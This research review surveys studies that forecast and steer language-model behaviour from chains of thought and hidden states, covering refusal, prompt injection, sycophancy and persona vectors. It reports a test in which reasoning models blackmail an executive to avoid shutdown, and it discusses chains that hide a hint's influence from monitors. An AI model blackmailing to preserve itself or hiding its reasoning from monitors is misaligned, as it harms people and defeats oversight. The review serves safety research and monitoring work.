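Most of a capable model's rollouts on a mathematics problem tend towards the same result, because the problem has a right answer. Choices such as whether to help with a doubtful request, or tell users that they were at fault in a quarrel, have no comparable right answer, and the same model often chooses differently across rollouts of the same prompt. A forecast therefore has to predict the probability of the behaviour, which can change a lot within the first sentence of the reasoning.

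### Where refusals form

Refusal in the chat models of 2024 was well suited to prediction from a single forward pass, because those models replied at once and their first few words, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", determined whether they refused. That year, Andy Arditi and other researchers found that a single direction in the hidden states largely controlled refusal. Changing the hidden states along that direction changed whether the model refused and hardly affected its other abilities.

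A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and it could settle on refusing or complying at any point in that chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts to four open models. Three had learned to reason by distillation (imitating a stronger model's output), and GPT-OSS-20B had learned by reinforcement learning. For each prompt they sampled five chains of thought, and for each chain five final answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

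If the prompt alone settled the outcome, all 25 answers would agree. If the reasoning settled it, the five answers that share a chain would agree, even where different chains led to different outcomes. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over prompts:

| Model | Average score | Spread, given the prompt | Spread, given the prompt and the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
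| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop between the last two columns is an artefact, because a standard deviation from five answers tends to come out lower than one from 25. If every answer to a prompt had a 10% chance of full compliance, whatever the chain, the measured spread would still fall from about 0.28 to about 0.17, a drop as large in proportion as Qwen3-8B's. GPT-OSS-20B's drop of more than 90% is far too large for this explanation, and on some prompts its compliance almost certainly depended on the chain. When a prompt asked for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal, ten answers sampled after each of GPT-OSS-20B's five chains had average scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0, 0 and 0.

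To find where in the chain of thought the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked 32 prompts of this kind for each of two models, cut the chains after successive sentences and sampled ten completions from each cut. The spread of outcomes fell sharply at the start in the distilled Llama model, often after a single sentence, but gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function, although the two models also differ in size.

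Small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the distilled model refused. On a request about identity theft, one opening noted that someone was asking how to commit the crime, and all 15 continuations ended in refusal. Another opening treated the question as the model's own, and its continuations scored 0.98 on average. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the other model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. No readout taken at the prompt could predict which opening the model will sample.

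The 2024 refusal direction carries over only partly to reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed a similar direction for each of four reasoning models, and intervening on it shifted the outcomes of all four. But the effect was less reliable than in the older chat models, and performance on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%. A projection onto one direction is therefore a poorer guide to refusal in reasoning models.

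### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked a probe's refusal score through the whole chain of thought. They trained the probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each of 256 texts, which were either refusals of harmful requests or answers to ordinary questions. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

In several models that often gave harmful answers, the score on harmful requests rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are mostly the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Models that did better on safety tests, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When the experimenters cut the reasoning short and made a model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

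Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may only be detecting harmful subject matter, which is present throughout the reasoning whether or not the model goes on to refuse. In the training data, every refusal answered a harmful request and every other example answered a harmless one, so a probe that detected only that would do equally well.

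The resampling results favour the plainer reading. Both groups studied the distilled Llama model. On the prompts where its chains of thought disagreed, the outcome was often settled after the opening sentence, yet the refusal score stays high until the closing tokens, even in runs already heading for compliance. The score therefore does not predict the answer.

The collapse does seem to be connected to behaviour. The closing tokens are the same in every run, so the drop in score there must come from earlier text, through attention. Yin and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that lowered the score there. Disabling a few of them reduced the share of harmful answers in the two distilled models from between 19% and 38% to below 10%. A readout at the closing tokens may therefore forecast behaviour well, but it is available only after the reasoning is over.

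### Six behaviours, sampled sentence by sentence

Kortukov and colleagues, whose ten-rollout method served earlier to define the behaviour probability, measured that probability directly all the way through the reasoning. Their models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and QwQ-32B, and they tested six behaviours:

- Myopic reward, wealth seeking and survival instinct are two-option questions, such as a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. A choice of letter need not match what a model does in a long answer.
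- Refusal uses harmful requests, and a judge model decides whether the answer gives substantial help.
- Prompt injection plants an extra instruction in the user's text. A run counts as positive if the answer contains a string showing that the model obeyed it.
- Sycophancy uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and most readers said yes. A run counts as sycophantic if the model takes the poster's side.

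They cut each of the ten responses per prompt after every sentence and sampled ten more completions from each cut (thirty for the Llama model, according to their appendix). This gave them an estimate of the behaviour's probability after each sentence.

Overall, 23% to 88% of prompts had mixed outcomes, and the share exceeded half for the Llama model on all six behaviours. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, and the parity results show, that runs can all agree even when the model hasn't decided before reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues, however, regard the model as having effectively decided beforehand wherever all ten runs agreed.

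Two responses to one refusal prompt began almost identically, with "Okay, so I need to" and "Alright, so I need to". After the first sentence, the probability of complying was 70% in one and 40% in the other. With thirty completions per estimate, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, and with ten it would be 1.4. The example was also hand-picked, so the exact figures are less reliable than the pattern, which agrees with the identity theft case.

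### How well the probes did

Resampling after every sentence takes too much compute for a deployed model, so Kortukov and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate the probability from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. They trained the probes on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. The mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and measured probabilities, was about 0.2 to 0.3 on the two-option questions and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 on the other behaviours. The prediction fell on the same side of 0.5 as the measurement 64% to 91% of the time, with the best result on refusal. This accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

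Some of the error is noise in the ten-rollout estimates, which miss a true probability of 0.5 by 0.12 on average.

Other features of the test inflate the probes' scores. The test points included sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour is already in the text. A constant guess also has high accuracy when a behaviour is rare, and GPT-OSS-20B made the wealth-seeking choice in only 7.7% of runs. The probes still had a lower mean absolute error than a constant guess in every combination. But Kortukov and colleagues did not compare them with a predictor that reads only the text, so it is unknown how much the hidden states add.

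### Detecting a behaviour and predicting one

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish detection features from prediction features in a model's hidden states. Detection features respond to text that already shows the behaviour, such as the apology that opens a refusal, while prediction features respond earlier, when the behaviour is only likely. Steering vectors usually come from finished answers, so they capture detection features.

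To test whether the features that detect a behaviour can also forecast it, they trained a probe of the same form on hidden states from final answers only and applied it to the reasoning. For all six behaviours, it did much worse than the probe trained on every sentence. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and closed in the final answer.

A probe that detects refusals in finished text can't be relied on to predict them. This caution probably applies to the refusal cliff too, since Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the ends of finished texts and applied it to reasoning.

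There is weaker support for the further claim that models represent detection and prediction differently. The detection probe was not trained on any hidden states from the reasoning, and classifiers often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of input. The probe might have failed because reasoning text differs from answer text, even if the model encoded both kinds of information in similar ways.

### Choosing sentences instead of adding a vector

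Kortukov and colleagues then used the prediction probes to control behaviour without directly altering the hidden states, in a method they call Future Probe Controlled Generation. The model writes ten candidates for its next sentence. A small non-linear probe reads the hidden state after each candidate and estimates the probability of the behaviour. The program keeps the candidate with the highest estimate, or the lowest if the aim is to suppress the behaviour, and the model continues from there.

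These are the shares of runs that showed each behaviour, without intervention and with the method set to suppress it:

| Behaviour | Llama 8B distilled | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 46.2% → 5.1% | 26.3% → 4.3% | 24.0% → 10.3% |
| Wealth seeking | 43.1% → 15.1% | 13.3% → 5.0% | 7.7% → 6.3% |
| Survival instinct | 47.0% → 22.6% | 50.3% → 33.0% | 51.8% → 34.7% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 70.2% → 29.0% | 48.3% → 35.7% | 15.7% → 3.3% |
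| Obeying an injected instruction | 61.6% → 28.2% | 79.3% → 72.7% | 85.3% → 58.0% |
| Sycophancy | 69.7% → 13.8% | 69.8% → 33.3% | 58.5% → 43.2% |

The method can also raise these rates, for example to 88.9% for the Llama model's myopic choices. These changes are better evidence for the probes than their accuracy is, because choosing sentences by a score unrelated to the outcome would not have changed the rates.

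For comparison, the researchers steered the same models with ordinary difference-of-averages vectors. They measured output quality by the share of responses that broke the required format and by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. On the Llama model they used only steering strengths at which fewer than 10% of responses broke the format. The two methods then changed behaviour by similar amounts, but steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 cases, while sentence selection raised it in only 1.

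Using selection to raise sycophancy made 15% of the Llama model's responses unusable, and using it to raise wealth seeking made 18% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses unusable.

Steering and selection were more evenly matched on the larger models. On GPT-OSS-20B, steering had a larger effect than selection on three behaviours, but it ruined almost every response on refusal, prompt injection and wealth seeking, where selection still worked. On QwQ-32B, steering usually had the stronger effect, but only selection affected survival instinct.

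This method's output is almost guaranteed to have low perplexity, because the model itself proposed every sentence. But if none of the ten candidates leans towards the desired behaviour, the probe has no useful sentence to choose, which may be why wealth seeking in GPT-OSS-20B rose only from 7.7% to 25.3%. The method also takes several times as much computation, although choosing between just two candidates already helped.

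Steering used a detection feature and changed the hidden states, while selection used a prediction feature and changed the text. The comparison therefore doesn't establish Kortukov and colleagues' claim that prediction features are the better target for intervention. Adding the prediction probe's direction to the hidden states would have separated the effect of the feature from the effect of the type of intervention.

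### Forecasting a safe answer from part of the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how much reasoning a probe needs before it can predict whether the answer to a harmful request will be safe, in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They used open models that had learned to reason from mathematics and science examples, without further safety training. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model answer from there and used an automatic judge to label the answer. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the last sentence before the cut.

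They first compared the probe with predictors that read the text of the complete reasoning. The scores are F1 for the safe class, multiplied by 100:

| Predictor | s1.1-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess at the base rate | 27.0 | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| ModernBERT, trained on the text | 43.6 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| Harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
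| Linear probe | 69.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |

The chain of thought often misled readers, because in some cases the model wrote that a request was illegal and still went on to give harmful instructions. Seven computer science students also did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't.

The probe's lead depends partly on the measure. F1 requires a cut-off, while the area under the precision-recall curve scores the ranking across all cut-offs. On the second measure, the best harmfulness classifier beat the probe on the distilled Llama model, 61.1 to 54.2, and the two were nearly level on the distilled Qwen model, at 53.2 and 52.7. Chan and colleagues' claim that the probe outperforms every text-based method clearly holds for s1.1-7B, but not for all the models.

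The probe's F1 on s1.1-7B rose steadily as it was given more of the reasoning chain, from about 50 with none of it to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues judge that a reliable forecast takes about half of the chain. For predicting an answer 50 sentences ahead, the F1 was only 35 to 40 when the probe was given at most five sentences, compared with 50 to 60 when it was given 30 or 40.

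Chan and colleagues also trained probes to predict the answer the model gives if it stops reasoning immediately. These probes predicted distant answers better than probes trained specifically to predict that far ahead. They infer that the early reasoning may largely settle the outcome and the later text elaborate on it. But each label comes from a single sampled answer, so the study can't measure how often another continuation of the same partial chain would have ended differently.

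A difference in training data probably explains why Chan and colleagues' probe transferred and Kortukov and colleagues' detection probe failed. Chan and colleagues' probe was trained on sentences of reasoning, before any answer existed, while the detection probe was trained on the answers themselves.

### Why one chain of thought is not enough

A researcher who reads a single chain can easily mistake a sentence that accompanies a decision for one that causes it. Macar and colleagues found an example when Qwen3-8B screened job applicants. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but, like a detection feature, has a minuscule causal effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer.

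They measure a sentence's counterfactual importance by resampling from the point just before it and keeping the runs in which a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. The importance is the distance between the two distributions of outcomes,

D(p‖r) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / r(a)), with the sum running over every outcome a

where p is the distribution with the sentence replaced and r the distribution with it kept. For a two-way outcome near 50%, a distance of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points.

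This measure misses the importance of ideas that come back. If the experimenters remove a sentence and the model writes much the same thing three sentences later, the outcome won't change even if the idea is essential. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again each time the idea reappears, and they call the number of rounds it takes to keep the idea out the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the importance using only runs in which the idea never appears, and call the result counterfactual++ importance.

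Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a well-known test in which a model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models respond with blackmail. The researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

Sentences in which the model put its own survival first had little measured importance, although a chain containing them, read alone, suggests that self-preservation drove the blackmail. They had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, mattered more. The simpler importance measure had shown little difference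 between the categories. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding, since a model could have a motive that doesn't appear in its text.

They also compared ways of editing a chain to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains hardly changed the outcome on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail completely. Experiments that insert text from elsewhere into a chain may therefore understate how much the reasoning matters.

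In another experiment, researchers told a distilled 14-billion-weight model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 questions on which this hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied progressively longer openings of that chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations of each. The share of continuations giving the hinted answer usually grew gradually, with no single sentence responsible. A monitor that looks for a single dishonest step in such a chain may find none, because the hint has slightly biased many steps.

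Running this many rollouts takes a lot of compute, and Macar and colleagues consider the approach better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model in use.

### What a reading during the reasoning gains

The highest possible accuracy rises as the model writes more. If the model is equally likely to write either of the two openings that led to compliance in 70% and 40% of runs, the maximum is 55% at the prompt and 65% after the first sentence. On the surrogacy request, where almost all runs from a given chain had the same outcome, the maximum rises from about 60% at the prompt to nearly 100% at the end of the chain.

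Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, measured how much of this gain a probe captures. In each conversation, a user shares personal worries, asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko kept questions that the models usually got right without this pressure and ran 20 rollouts from every sentence of the reasoning. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the anchor was the sentence in which the model cited this as a reason to prefer the user's answer.

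Linear probes for these anchors had the following balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model | Last token of the prompt | End of the anchor sentence |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

The gain is between 8.5 and 17.8 points. Duszenko rightly concludes that the prompt does not determine sycophancy, but 68.3% is well above chance, so in some models the prompt already carries a fair amount of information about it. The later reading also comes after the model has written the anchor sentence, which may state its agreement outright.

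A classifier given only word counts matched the probe on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model (74.4% against 74.0%) and beat it on Falcon (75.9% against 67.2%). The probe was clearly better only on the Llama model (91.9% against 76.7%). These figures use a looser definition of an anchor, a change of 20 points in the success rate rather than 50. The anchor counts also seem inconsistent. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in the Llama model's 509 chains, concentrated in the 101 sycophantic ones. A success rate can't fall by 50 points ten times in one chain without rising in between, yet only 360 sentences raised it that much.

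Comparing several answers to the same prompt, as some of the studies of mathematical success did, is a stricter test of what the reasoning adds. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports this comparison for harmful and safe answers. Monitors given only the prompt ranked the answers near chance, as expected. The best probe on the hidden states of the reasoning reached an AUC of 0.696, but a monitor given the text of the reasoning did as well or better. The probe was at some disadvantage because its hidden states came from a different model that processed the finished text.

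*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) finds that in 3% to 12% of samples, the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. It also finds that changes in a probe's score over the course of the reasoning predict behaviour better than a single score does. A probe read only at the prompt can't track these changes.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training a model so that its reasoning better indicates whether its response will be safe. After this training, two text monitors and a linear probe all predicted the safety of sampled continuations more accurately on three benchmarks.

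## Trait directions: predicting and changing the character of long answers

Flattery, rudeness and fabrication are usually harder to identify than refusal because they vary in degree and can spread over hundreds of tokens, with no single word that settles the question. Researchers therefore have a second language model, the judge, read the whole answer and score the trait, often from 0 to 100. They also look for a direction in the answering model's hidden states that is associated with the trait, and use it to predict the score from the prompt or to change the score by steering.

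### A direction built from whole answers

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three other researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which adapts the method, lists the steps. A strong language model writes forty questions, a scoring guide for the judge, and five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. The model under study answers half of the questions ten times under each system prompt, which gives 1,000 answers for each type of prompt. The judge then discards answers that don't match their system prompts.

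For each remaining answer, the researchers average the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens. The persona vector, v, is the average for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it. Because of the averaging over tokens, v describes something the hidden states share throughout an answer rather than the state at a single position. The method needs little human work, so others have run it on a much larger scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic", with 2,400 rollouts on each side of every trait.

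The direction v comes from finished answers, so it is a detection feature in Kortukov and colleagues' sense. Its usefulness for prediction needs a separate test.

### Forecasting the trait from the prompt

Chen's team ran that test by projecting the hidden state at the last prompt token onto v and comparing the result with the judge's score for the response that followed. The comparison needs prompts that lead to different amounts of the trait. The easiest way to get them is to instruct the model in the system prompt to show or avoid the trait, and this makes a high correlation easy to reach.

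Suppose half of the prompts tell the model to flatter the user and lead to an average score of 80, while the other half forbid flattery and lead to an average of 20. Within each half, the scores have a standard deviation of 10. A projection that detected only which instruction the prompt contained would correlate with the scores at

30 / √(30² + 10²) = 0.95

Within either half its correlation would be zero. Bulut raised much the same objection to probes for mathematical success, where the confounder was the difficulty of the problem rather than the instruction. The correlation among prompts of the same type is the one that matters for monitoring ordinary conversations, where nobody has openly asked for flattery.

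Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, showed forecasts of this kind to people designing chatbots. They built vectors for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, from 400 answers per trait before filtering. The forecast for a system prompt is the projection of the hidden state at its last token onto the vector, divided by the vector's length. To check the forecasts, they had another model write system prompts asking for each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level, and fitted a straight line to the levels and the forecasts. The line explained 73% to 90% of the variance for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

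These figures compare the forecast with the level the prompt requested, not with the chatbot's replies. They show that the hidden state encodes an instruction to be formal, which anyone could also learn by reading the prompt, but not that the model follows that instruction. Karny and colleagues also picked the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts, which makes the fit look slightly better than it is. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The team suspected noise from averaging over more tokens, but the forecast uses only the last token, so the cause is unclear.

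Eighty people then each designed a chatbot for emotional support and guessed how strongly their system prompt would bring out each trait. The guesses differed significantly from the forecasts on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. People expected their chatbots to be more honest, factual and encouraging than forecast, and less serious and less sycophantic. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But they judged the guesses against forecasts made from the projection, so where a user and the forecast disagree, either could be wrong.

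Forty-two of the participants saw the forecasts as a chart before they started chatting. They rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they wrote no more drafts than the others (1.64 against 1.58) and ended up with chatbots whose forecast traits were no different. They also reported more trust in the chatbot (5.60 against 5.13). This combination is worrying because nobody has systematically compared the forecasts with what the chatbots went on to write, which would have tested the tool. One participant explicitly asked for truth and honesty, noticed that they had little weight in the chart, and then got false information from the chatbot.

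### Traits that steering moves and traits it doesn't

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors to change answers. Their audit covers 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They added αv to the hidden states at one layer in every forward pass, raised the strength α from 0 to 2.5, and had a judge score about 200 answers at each setting. They then labelled each trait:

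- Natural: the unsteered answers already average at least 70, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- Steerable: the unsteered average is below 70, and steering adds at least 10.
- Intractable: the unsteered average is below 70 and steering adds little, or the model won't produce examples from which to build a vector.

The counts of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order, were:

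| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (e.g. empathy, premature reassurance) | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (e.g. sarcasm, sycophancy) | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary school teaching (e.g. patience, playfulness) | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agents (e.g. resourcefulness, autonomy) | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The GPT-OSS-20B results leave out one general trait, "evil", because the model refused to write the examples. Steering had its largest effect on hyperbole, which rose by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in GPT-OSS-20B. It also raised hallucination by 39 points in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy by 33 in GPT-OSS-20B. It hardly changed the traits that make a good assistant. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training turns some behaviours into defaults and that steering mostly brings out departures from them.

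Part of that conclusion follows from how the labels are defined. A trait that averages 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, so it can't count as steerable however strongly the vector acts on it. Testing whether a model's patience resists steering would require subtracting the vector, which the audit didn't do systematically. Zeng and colleagues propose skipping the steering and predicting the label from the unsteered score. This was right for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in GPT-OSS-20B, but this result has the same problem, because the unsteered score is half of the label's definition.

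The audit also has no random vectors for comparison, and GPT-OSS-20B judged the answers, including its own. However, its scores followed those of GPT-4.1-mini on three traits in a third model.

Zeng and colleagues induced the "evil" trait by another route. They built the vector in a publicly available version of GPT-OSS-20B that someone had fine-tuned to weaken its safety behaviour, then added it to the original model. At the best setting, the answers averaged 61.6 out of 100 for evil. When the model still refused, its chain of thought approached harmful content and then turned back to the safety policy. The vector was present in every forward pass of those runs too, but the text the model had already written was enough to overcome it.

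The effect of adding two vectors is harder to predict than the effect of adding one. When both vectors were added at full strength for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B, both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both fell sharply in 40. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of those pairs. The vectors were on average slightly more alike in the pairs where both traits fell than in the pairs where both stayed strong (a cosine of 0.24 against 0.13), so similar directions don't necessarily reinforce each other.

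### Steering scored by one letter

The audit judged complete answers, which is slow and needs a judge, but many steering studies use a much faster measure. The prompt gives a question and two options, (A) and (B), one of which shows the trait. The score is the logit margin at the position where the model writes its choice, which is the logit of the trait option's letter minus that of the other letter. Steering succeeds if the margin rises. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) call this margin the model's propensity for the trait in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They measure it at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a line, whose slope they call steerability. If the average margin is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5.

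In this set-up, a model shows sycophancy by choosing the sycophantic option, and its paragraphs are not tested for flattery. The averages also hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two chat models and found several in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some answer letters were also easier to steer towards than others, even though the researchers had randomised which letter stood for the trait.

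Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, gave a mathematical reason to build steering vectors from differences of averages. Suppose h₊ and h₋ are the hidden states for the same question with the trait's answer and with the opposite answer. The vector v that minimises

mean of |h₊ − h₋ − v|²

is the mean of the differences h₊ − h₋, since the mean is always the constant with the smallest average squared distance from a set of points. On letters the method did beat its rivals. With steering towards refusal, for example, Llama-2-7B chose the refusing option 90% of the time, against 64% to 80% for the other methods. But the hidden states in the theorem come from the answer letter. It guarantees the best average match at that position and is silent about the next three hundred tokens. Im and Li did also have GPT-4 score free-form answers, so by 2025 some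 researchers were measuring both.

### What a letter score measures

A direction can raise the score of the correct answer letter because it encodes the letter itself, not the concept the letter stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected, a direction for the concept "expected" should favour A, while a direction for the letter should still favour C.

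Steering mostly affected the model's preference between letters, rather than between their meanings. With the original assignment, steering shifted the margin by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, it shifted the margin between the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, and the margin between the intended meanings by −0.97 to 2.18. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the effect on the letters. A direction built from the hidden state at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, had almost no effect on the letters.

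The result depends on the model and the task. In a fuller test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, unlike the other three models. On questions about whether actions are good or bad, the average over the four models also followed the meaning. The fixed assignment of letters also made the failure likely. When Gao and colleagues averaged directions over all six assignments, the preference for the old letter shrank in every model.

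### From letters to paragraphs

The first-token experiments found that multiple-choice scores disagree with written answers even in unsteered models. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering gains on multiple-choice questions carry over to written answers. They applied published steering directions for three behaviours to Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and had the models answer the published open questions in up to 100 tokens. Three judge models scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median score. Two people also scored 180 of the answers without knowing which were steered, and a third settled large differences. The final human scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.927.

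The first two columns of figures give the change in the letter margin, and the last two the change in the judges' score:

| Behaviour | Letters, 7B | Letters, 13B | Open text, 7B | Open text, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +2.82 | +3.81 | +0.29 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | +2.80 | +3.76 | −0.36 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | +1.74 | +0.49 |

Across both models, the effect on open text was +1.60 for hallucination, +1.11 for sycophancy and −0.13 for refusal. (The two hallucination figures average 1.51, so the paper is slightly inconsistent here.) The letter results were therefore misleading for two of the three behaviours. For refusal, the average gain of 3.28 multiplies the odds of the refusing letter by about 27, yet the written answers contained no more refusals. For sycophancy, steering seemed to have failed or backfired, judging by the letters, but the written answers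 became more sycophantic.

The refusal result may have arisen because the unsteered models already refused nearly all of the questions, so steering could hardly make them refuse more, though it could still make their choice between two letters more lopsided. One judge, GPT-5.1, gave an average change of 0.00 with a confidence interval of zero width, which suggests that its scores for the refusal questions were the same with and without steering. A preference for one letter probably doesn't explain the result, since the gain on the letters was about the same after the researchers swapped A and B.

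Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a similar comparison on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The letter score here is the probability of the option that shows the behaviour, with the two options' probabilities rescaled to add to 1. Raj chose the layer and strength that changed this probability the most on one set of questions, but rejected any strength that might lower accuracy by more than 3 points on any of three general benchmarks. Over all the settings chosen with accuracy-loss limits of 1, 3 and 5 points, the average gain in letter score was 0.125 on the questions used to choose them and 0.124 on new ones.

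Each model then wrote long answers to 24 open questions per behaviour, with steering in both directions and without it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored them from 0 to 4 without knowing the condition:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed in the expected order. Raj could reduce refusal but not increase it, which agrees with the first study and may be because refusal was already near its maximum without steering. Hallucination rose slightly when Raj steered in either direction, so the most likely cause is general damage to the answers rather than a change in the model's tendency to invent things.

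Steering did damage that the three benchmarks missed. At the same strengths, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 10.24 points on average. Llama 3.1 failed to end its answer within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 questions when steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. A score based on a single answer letter can't detect this failure. Raj excluded the questions with unfinished answers from the comparison.

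### Why the two studies disagree on hallucination

Gao's team found a clear increase in hallucination, while Raj found no orderly effect. Most of this disagreement disappears when the results are separated by model. Gao's increase came almost entirely from Llama-2-13B. In Llama-2-7B, the change was +0.29 on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −0.65 to +1.24. Raj tested that 7B model and three others of similar size, but none as large as 13B. The rise of 0.22 on Raj's four-point scale would be about 0.55 on a ten-point scale. This conversion is rough because the scoring guides differ, but the two studies' results for small models are compatible.

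The designs also differ in ways that would favour a larger effect in the first study. Gao and colleagues steered open answers at twice the strength they used for letters, with no limit on lost accuracy, while Raj excluded settings that lowered benchmark scores too much. The answers in the first study were at most 100 tokens long. An unsteered model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer answer, which could hide the effect of steering, though neither study tested this. Only Gao and colleagues checked their judges against people.

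Raj applied the same hallucination directions to two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions that was not used to build them. The score moved the intended way in seven of eight cases. The directions carried over to new questions when the answer was still a choice between two options, so new questions alone don't explain the failure.

Vectors built from whole answers may work better on open text than vectors built at a letter, given the audit's 39-point gain for hallucination in Qwen3-8B. But the audit used a different model and judge, and didn't limit the loss of other abilities. None of these studies compared the two kinds of vector on the same model at matched strengths.

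### One answer or the average of many

Trait scores vary a good deal by chance from answer to answer, but averaging many answers removes most of this variation. In the part of the audit for which Zeng and colleagues kept individual scores, answers at the same setting had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The average of 200 independent answers would then have a standard error of about 1 point (15/√200).

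This changes how good a forecast can look. Suppose the true average for a trait varies between system prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a forecast gives each prompt's average exactly. Its correlation with single answers would be

10 / √(10² + 15²) = 0.55

and its correlation with averages of 200 answers would be

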